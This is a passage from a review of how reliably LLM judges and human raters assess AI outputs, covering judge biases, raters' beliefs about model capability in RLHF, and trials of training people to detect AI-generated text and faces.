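| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | joint 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 7 | joint 6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between JudgeBench and RewardBench is about 0.89, which is good evidence of a skill common to both. MT-Bench's correlation with each is only about 0.5. This may be because MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, so a judge can gain or lose points depending on whether it shares their tastes. Another possible reason is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were all between 0.38 and 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, so small differences could change the ranking a great deal.

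Much of the 0.89 correlation comes from the gap between strong and weak models. Among the ten best judges on JudgeBench, the rank correlation with RewardBench is only about 0.24, though ten judges are too few for a precise estimate and the best scores on RewardBench were very close together. A JudgeBench score can help an employer avoid a poor judge for another task, but it gives little help in choosing between good ones.

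A judge's rank might also depend on the subject, even when the format stays the same. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. One conversation in each pair contained a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of something said earlier. A judge scored a point only if it chose the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the kind of flaw. The ranking of the judges changed little when the researchers used only some of the results, applied a looser standard for a correct answer or calculated the ratings by another method. None of these checks compared the rankings between subjects. If the same judges were best in all three subjects, this would be weaker evidence of a general skill than the same result from three unrelated tasks, because one procedure produced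 all the tests.

A judge's accuracy can also depend on conditions within a task. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on six benchmarks and measured their accuracy separately under eight conditions, such as reordered answers, changes in length and important omissions. Accuracy varied substantially between conditions, and a judge's strengths on one benchmark carried over unevenly to others. Two judges with the same overall accuracy could therefore fail on different outputs.

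Training a model specifically as a judge does not guarantee that it will judge well across different tasks either. In *JudgePanel* (2026), specialised judges did not consistently outperform general-purpose models on four benchmarks. Even large specialised judges, with 70 billion parameters, did well on some benchmarks and poorly on others. Most specialised judges also favoured an answer because of its position.

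### Consistent judges that are still wrong

A model judge can give nearly the same verdict every time and still be biased. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but strongly preferred one position. Each pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time. Length had almost no effect on any of the 21 judges, with correlations of about 0.01 or less between the difference in length and the verdict. This differs greatly from the bias towards longer answers that researchers found in 2023, though Norman and colleagues used only one set of instructions.

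Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested whether judges remain consistent when the instructions change in ways that should not matter. They introduced typing errors, added line breaks or replaced some words with synonyms. They then used an item response model to separate the quality of each output from the effect of the wording. To pass, a judge needed to meet two standards:

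- The spread of estimated quality among outputs with the same score had to vary by less than 10% between versions of the instructions.
- At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect real differences between outputs, not uncertainty in the estimates.

The same judge could pass on one quality and fail on another. For news summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, factual consistency and fluency, but failed on coherence because its scores depended too much on the wording. Gemini 2.5 passed on coherence and failed on the other three. Across all seven judges, nine of 28 combinations of judge and quality passed for summaries, but only two of 35 passed for chatbot dialogue, one of them right at the limit.

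Some of these failures were probably due more to the task than to the judge. All seven judges failed the second standard when they rated whether a reply was understandable, a question they could answer only with yes or no. An employer who saw only one judge's result might replace that judge when a more detailed scale would help more.

A judge can pass Choi and colleagues' test and still be inaccurate. Agreement with human labels does not prove accuracy either, because the labels may themselves be poor, as Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*. They also found that researchers who tested model judges on one well-known set of summaries often changed the task. The original raters compared five summaries at once and scored their fluency from one to five. Later studies had models score one summary at a time or compare two, sometimes with a different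 definition of fluency or none.

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite research in which model judges confused separate qualities, such as fluency and relevance. This could make a judge's skill appear more general than it is. If a judge scores every quality of a summary from one overall impression, those scores will tend to be all right or all wrong together.

People and model judges may agree about quality but find different outputs difficult to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found this when comparing the two groups on summaries, after allowing for factors such as severity. An employer could therefore have people recheck the outputs on which model judges are least stable, instead of a random sample.

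### What raters believe about the model

Unlike model judges, people usually hold explicit beliefs about how capable a model is. As described earlier, people who often use AI for writing can be very good at recognising its prose. Knowing what a model can do may also change which output a rater should prefer.

Suppose an AI agent proposes two ways to update a company's database. One is quick but will destroy records if the agent makes a mistake, while the other is slower and makes a backup first. A rater who thinks the agent never makes mistakes will prefer the quick plan, and one who thinks it often does will prefer the backup, even if both understand the plans equally well. Which preference is better for training depends on how reliable the agent is.

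Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, analysed this problem mathematically. They compared an agent trained on a rater's preferences with the best agent that any set of preferences over the same examples could produce. For a simple agent that follows every preference exactly, they proved that:

performance ≥ best achievable performance − δ / (1 − γ)

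Here δ is the rater's largest error in predicting how well things will turn out if the agent takes an action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a δ of 1 could reduce total performance by up to 10, though the actual loss may be much smaller.

They then simulated an agent crossing a small grid with a goal and some cliffs. The agent moved at random a certain percentage of the time. A simulated rater chose between routes using an assumed value for that percentage, which could be right or wrong. The table shows the trained agent's average total reward.

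| Random moves the rater assumed | Agent really made 0% | Agent really made 10% | Agent really made 30% | Agent really made 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The agent did best in three of the four cases when the rater correctly judged how often it moved at random. When 50% of the agent's moves were random, a rater who assumed only 10% were random taught it to walk too close to the cliffs. The exception was an agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the rater assumed it made none, so being slightly wrong about a model is not always harmful.

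Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about an agent change real people's preferences. Some participants first watched a simulated self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips showing legal driving, one faster and one more cautious in each pair. The researchers analysed only the answers that participants were extremely confident in, from 138 people, 46 in each group.

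People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small: ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would prefer more caution than a randomly chosen person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The experiment did not train a car on these preferences, so the evidence that mistaken beliefs make an agent worse comes from the theory and the simulation.

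This effect probably matters most when raters judge an agent's plans or a course of action that the model will have to continue. It should matter less for a finished medical summary, because whether the summary contains the wrong dose doesn't depend on what the rater thinks of the model. An employer can reduce mistaken beliefs by showing raters a representative sample of the model's recent work, including its failures. Dandekar and colleagues warn that a selective sample would manipulate the raters instead. Morabito and colleagues' experiment with flattering and unflattering descriptions showed that first impressions of a model can persist even after people have used it.

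## Whether training makes raters more accurate

An employer that cannot recruit enough accurate raters may try to train the ones it has. A course can raise their scores without making them better at telling good outputs from bad, so it helps to know why the scores rose.

| What the course changes | What happens to the scores |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the guidelines | Raters match the key more often on items that the guidelines decide, such as whether a missing deadline fails an answer. The gain may vanish under another employer's guidelines. |
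| Attention to the right cues | Sensitivity rises on outputs that contain those cues, such as invented references. It may fall where a cue is misleading. |
| Severity | Raters catch more bad outputs and wrongly flag more good ones, or fewer of both. The criterion moves but sensitivity does not. |
| Sensitivity itself | Raters catch more bad outputs without flagging more good ones, even when the faults are of kinds the course never mentioned. |

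Percent correct can rise in all four cases. Carla, for example, would have scored higher if someone had simply persuaded her to flag less.

### Testing a course fairly

Suppose raters average 70% before a course and 80% after it. Some of them would have improved anyway as they got used to the task, and the later items may have been easier. To measure the effect of the course itself, the employer should:

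1. Assign raters at random to the course or to a control group that gets no training.
2. Test both groups before the course, and again afterwards on new items, so that nobody can succeed by remembering answers.
3. Retest both groups some weeks later.
4. Give both groups a second task that the course did not cover, to see whether the skill transfers.

If the controls also start at 70% and reach 76% through practice, the course has added 4 points:

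(80 − 70) − (76 − 70) = 4

If the trained raters score 78% a month later and the controls still score 76%, half of that benefit has gone.

A gain of 4 points is hard to detect. With 50 items in each test, individual raters' changes in score might have a standard deviation of about 10 points, much of it due to luck. The employer would then need about 100 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

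Control groups can also get worse. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), a study of 1,054 people who judged whether a person or an AI wrote news texts, found that performance declined after about 30 items. If tired raters perform the same after a course as before it, the course may have helped them, but researchers would need a control group to detect this.

When a course drops the raters who fail, the group's average accuracy can rise even if nobody has learned anything. For example, if half of 100 trainees are right 80% of the time and the other half 60%, they average 70%. Suppose the course teaches them nothing, but its final test removes 40 of the weaker raters and, through bad luck, 10 of the stronger ones. The 50 who remain average 76%. An employer may be glad to have these 50, but could have selected them with the test alone. To measure learning, the employer has to count everyone assigned to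 the course, including those who failed or left.

### Practice and selection in diagnosing skin lesions

People can also select themselves. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* (Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood, 2024) analysed data from an app on which 315 people, more than half of them medical students, sorted images of skin lesions into seven types. People got feedback after answering on three-quarters of the images, which were for training, and no feedback on the rest, which were for testing. They did not know which kind they were seeing until they had answered.

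The average person was right on 43% of test images, but 58% of all labels on test images were right because accurate people labelled far more images. Practice with feedback may have made them accurate, but people who found the task easy may also have carried on while others gave up. Daily prizes for the best performers gave them a reason to continue. The app had no control group, so its data cannot fully separate these explanations. Practice did not guarantee high accuracy. The most active person labelled more than 10,000 training images and was right on 60% of test images, while the 26 people who labelled between 1,000 and 3,000 training images averaged 65%.

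Hasan and colleagues also used the training images to decide whose answers to trust. They compared ordinary majority votes with methods that kept only the people who did best on training images, gave those people's votes more weight, or did both. An earlier analysis of the same data found that weighting votes by accuracy on training images can improve the labels on test images. This method works as long as the people who are accurate on training images are also accurate on test images, even if no one learns from the training.

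### Teaching people to recognise AI text

Brief training raised accuracy only slightly in an early experiment. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked online workers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 52% among workers who first read instructions about useful and misleading cues, 53% among those who compared three pairs of texts, and 55% among those who practised on three texts and then saw the answers with explanations.

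Only the practice texts produced a statistically significant gain overall, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Workers who had practised identified about 50% of the AI texts, compared with 36% for untrained workers. The published accuracies imply that the share of human texts wrongly flagged as AI rose only from about 36% to 39%, so sensitivity probably improved, from about 0 to 0.3. But the untrained workers came from an earlier round of the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

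Longer practice may work better when raters are rewarded for accuracy. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), university students read passages that began with human writing and tried to spot the sentence where an AI took over. One class got the same course credit whatever their scores, and did not improve over successive rounds (a correlation of −0.06). Another class got credit according to their scores, along with a detailed guide to recognising AI text, and did improve (0.42). The study compared two existing classes and introduced the guide and the reward together, so its results cannot show which of them helped. Both classes saw the right answer after every round, so feedback alone was apparently not enough for students who had nothing to gain from a high score.

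Feedback alone improved accuracy in a randomised experiment with 254 Czech speakers. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed people 17 pairs of short texts, and each pair had one text by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those who learned the answer after each pair were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who learned only their final result. Only the group given feedback after each pair improved during the session. Participants could not have raised their scores just by becoming more suspicious of AI, because every pair contained exactly one AI text.

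Much of the gain seems to have come from people relying less on the false belief that human text is easier to read. Without feedback, their odds of a right answer were about eight times as high when the text they found easier to read was the human one as when it wasn't. With feedback, the odds were about three times as high. Feedback also made confidence a better guide to accuracy. People without it did worse than chance when they were most certain, while people with it were usually right when they felt sure. The experiment used a single session and text from one model, so it does not show whether the improvement would last or transfer.

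There is less evidence on whether training helps people find mistakes in AI text than on whether it helps them recognise AI text. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, seeing wrong figures early on made no meaningful difference. The scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study did better with the list of error types, but they were also looking at the answers a second time, which might by itself explain the improvement.

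### Training people to spot AI images

Many trials have taught people to tell AI-made faces from real ones. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the fair test above. It randomly assigned 184 people to either a lesson on visible flaws, such as distorted earrings and unnaturally smooth skin, or an optional five-minute coffee break. Everyone judged 16 faces beforehand and 16 new ones afterwards. The sensitivity and criterion in the table are approximate because they are calculated from each group's average rates.

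| Group | AI faces caught | Real faces wrongly flagged | Percent correct | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, before | 57% | 22% | 67.4% | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Trained, after | 79% | 37% | 71.1% | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| Controls, before | 58% | 21% | 68.1% | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Controls, after | 58% | 22% | 68.3% | 0.99 | 0.29 |

The lesson raised the share of correct answers by about 3.5 percentage points. Sensitivity rose slightly, but people also became much more willing to call a face AI-made. This did little harm in the experiment because half the faces were AI-made. If only 10% had been, the same people would have been right about 76% of the time before the lesson and 65% after it. A similar lesson on errors in chatbot answers could make raters' labels less accurate if most of the answers were good.

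In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to one of five short lessons or a control group. The lessons improved recognition of AI images by up to 13 percentage points without making people more doubtful of real ones.

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute course with 57 example images. The analysts' accuracy at telling real images from AI-generated ones rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because they became better at recognising real images. With so few analysts, the true gain could plausibly be from about 3 to 15 points. Two halves of the group saw the image sets in opposite orders, so easier images cannot explain the rise.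 But practice might explain part of it, because every analyst took the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

Some of the largest gains came from people who started below chance because they assumed well-proportioned, familiar faces were real. Someone who is right 30% of the time for this reason could reach 70% by reversing every answer, without noticing anything new. University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) describes DISCERN-AI, a 15-to-20-minute course that corrects this mistake by teaching people that proportionate, familiar faces are more likely to be AI-made and memorable ones more likely to be real. Trained people caught more AI faces and wrongly flagged fewer real ones.

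Most of the results suggest that the training course helped people tell real faces from AI-generated ones. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 people in total, three of which compared the course with a control task. People who took the course scored above chance, while those who didn't scored below chance. In the two experiments with a later retest, people who had taken the course still scored above chance after 20 days.

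In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) also taught people to attend to general qualities, such as symmetry and attractiveness. All 45 participants improved on faces they had not seen in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Accuracy can nearly double only if it starts at around 50% or lower, so correcting a mistaken belief probably explains much of this gain too. Results from a separate group that took the test twice without training showed that practice did not cause the gain.

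Training does not necessarily close the gap between raters. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave super-recognisers and people with typical face-recognition ability a five-minute lesson on visible flaws in AI-generated faces. They compared the trained groups with separate untrained samples, so some of the differences may come from how participants were recruited.

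| Group | Sensitivity, untrained | Sensitivity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary people | −0.49 | −0.07 |

The benefit of training did not differ significantly between super-recognisers and ordinary people. Trained ordinary people did about as well as untrained super-recognisers, so an employer who wanted the most accurate raters would have to both select and train them. Gauthier suggests that people with greater object recognition ability might gain the most from training. In one of her experiments, these people learned faster which faces were AI-made, even though nobody told them whether their answers were right.

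### Teaching raters a shared standard

Research on how managers rate employees is older, and rating employees has more in common with giving quality labels. Early courses warned managers about common errors such as leniency, but the results were inconsistent. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative in 1981 called frame-of-reference training, in which raters learn what good and poor performance look like on each dimension. They usually do this by rating examples and comparing their scores with the standard. A course for AI raters could do the same with sample answers that deserve a 2, a 4 and a 6 for accuracy.

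Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 review, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared four kinds of training and treated rating accuracy as a separate outcome from leniency and halo, which is letting an overall impression influence every score. The distinction matters because a rater can become less lenient by lowering every score, including those that were already right. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, updated the review with more than four times as many studies and concluded that frame-of-reference training effectively improves rating accuracy.

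Frame-of-reference training seems to work by changing what raters think good performance is. *Evaluating Frame-of-Reference Rater Training Effectiveness Using Performance Schema Accuracy* found that trained raters' ideas of performance were closer to a reference standard than those of untrained raters. Raters whose ideas were closer to the standard rated more accurately.

### Closer to the truth, or to the author of the guidelines

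If the standard is wrong, training raters on it will teach them its mistakes. In the earlier example, the answer key was right 90% of the time, and the two raters' true accuracies were 75% and 95%. If a course teaches both raters to reproduce the key perfectly, errors included, both will score 100% against it. Their true accuracy will be 90%, which is 15 points higher than before for the first rater and 5 points lower for the second.

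Agreement among trained raters doesn't show that training made them more accurate either. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, workers who read instructions before judging stories agreed with one another the most, though still very little. Their accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

Tests against outside facts are more convincing. In the face trials, the gold label records whether a camera or an AI produced the image, so a gain in sensitivity means that raters got better at telling the two apart. *Restructured frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy* (Tsai, Wee and Koh, 2019) reports five studies in which 1,143 people rated employees such as sales representatives and teachers. The studies tested a version of the usual training course redesigned to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial judgement. Compared with a control group, the new course improved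 accuracy at least twice as much as the usual one. In two of the studies, ratings after the new course were also more closely related to objective measures of the employees' performance, so those gains went beyond agreement with the author of the standard.

A training course on judging qualities such as a chatbot's warmth is meant to make raters agree with the guidelines. If the course teaches raters to find false claims, an employer can test them on planted mistakes that it did not cover.

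### When the next model arrives

A course that teaches raters the flaws of one model may become useless when the next model no longer has them. Untrained workers in Clark and colleagues' study were right 58% of the time about text from GPT-2 but 50% of the time about text from its successor, GPT-3. People in Gray and colleagues' study found faces from StyleGAN3 harder to detect than people in earlier studies had found faces from StyleGAN2. Gray and colleagues expect lessons on visible flaws to help less as the flaws become rarer.

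Rehman and colleagues ran a small test of whether training transfers between kinds of image generator. After their lesson, people spotted 63% of faces from a StyleGAN2 generator, up from 25%. For faces from a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, the rate rose only from 89% to 95%, and the trained group did not do significantly better than the controls. But the diffusion faces were already easy to spot, which left little room for improvement, and each test included only four faces of each kind.

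Dawel and colleagues argue that general qualities such as symmetry may stay useful longer than particular flaws. They have tested this only on StyleGAN faces, and Dawel said in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that the team still needs to find out whether the training works for other AI-made faces.

Some lessons for raters should depend less on which model they are rating. Checking a medical summary against its source will reveal a wrong dose whichever model wrote the summary, whereas looking for stock phrases helps only while models use them. Comparing trained and untrained raters on gold items from each new model will show whether a course still improves accuracy.
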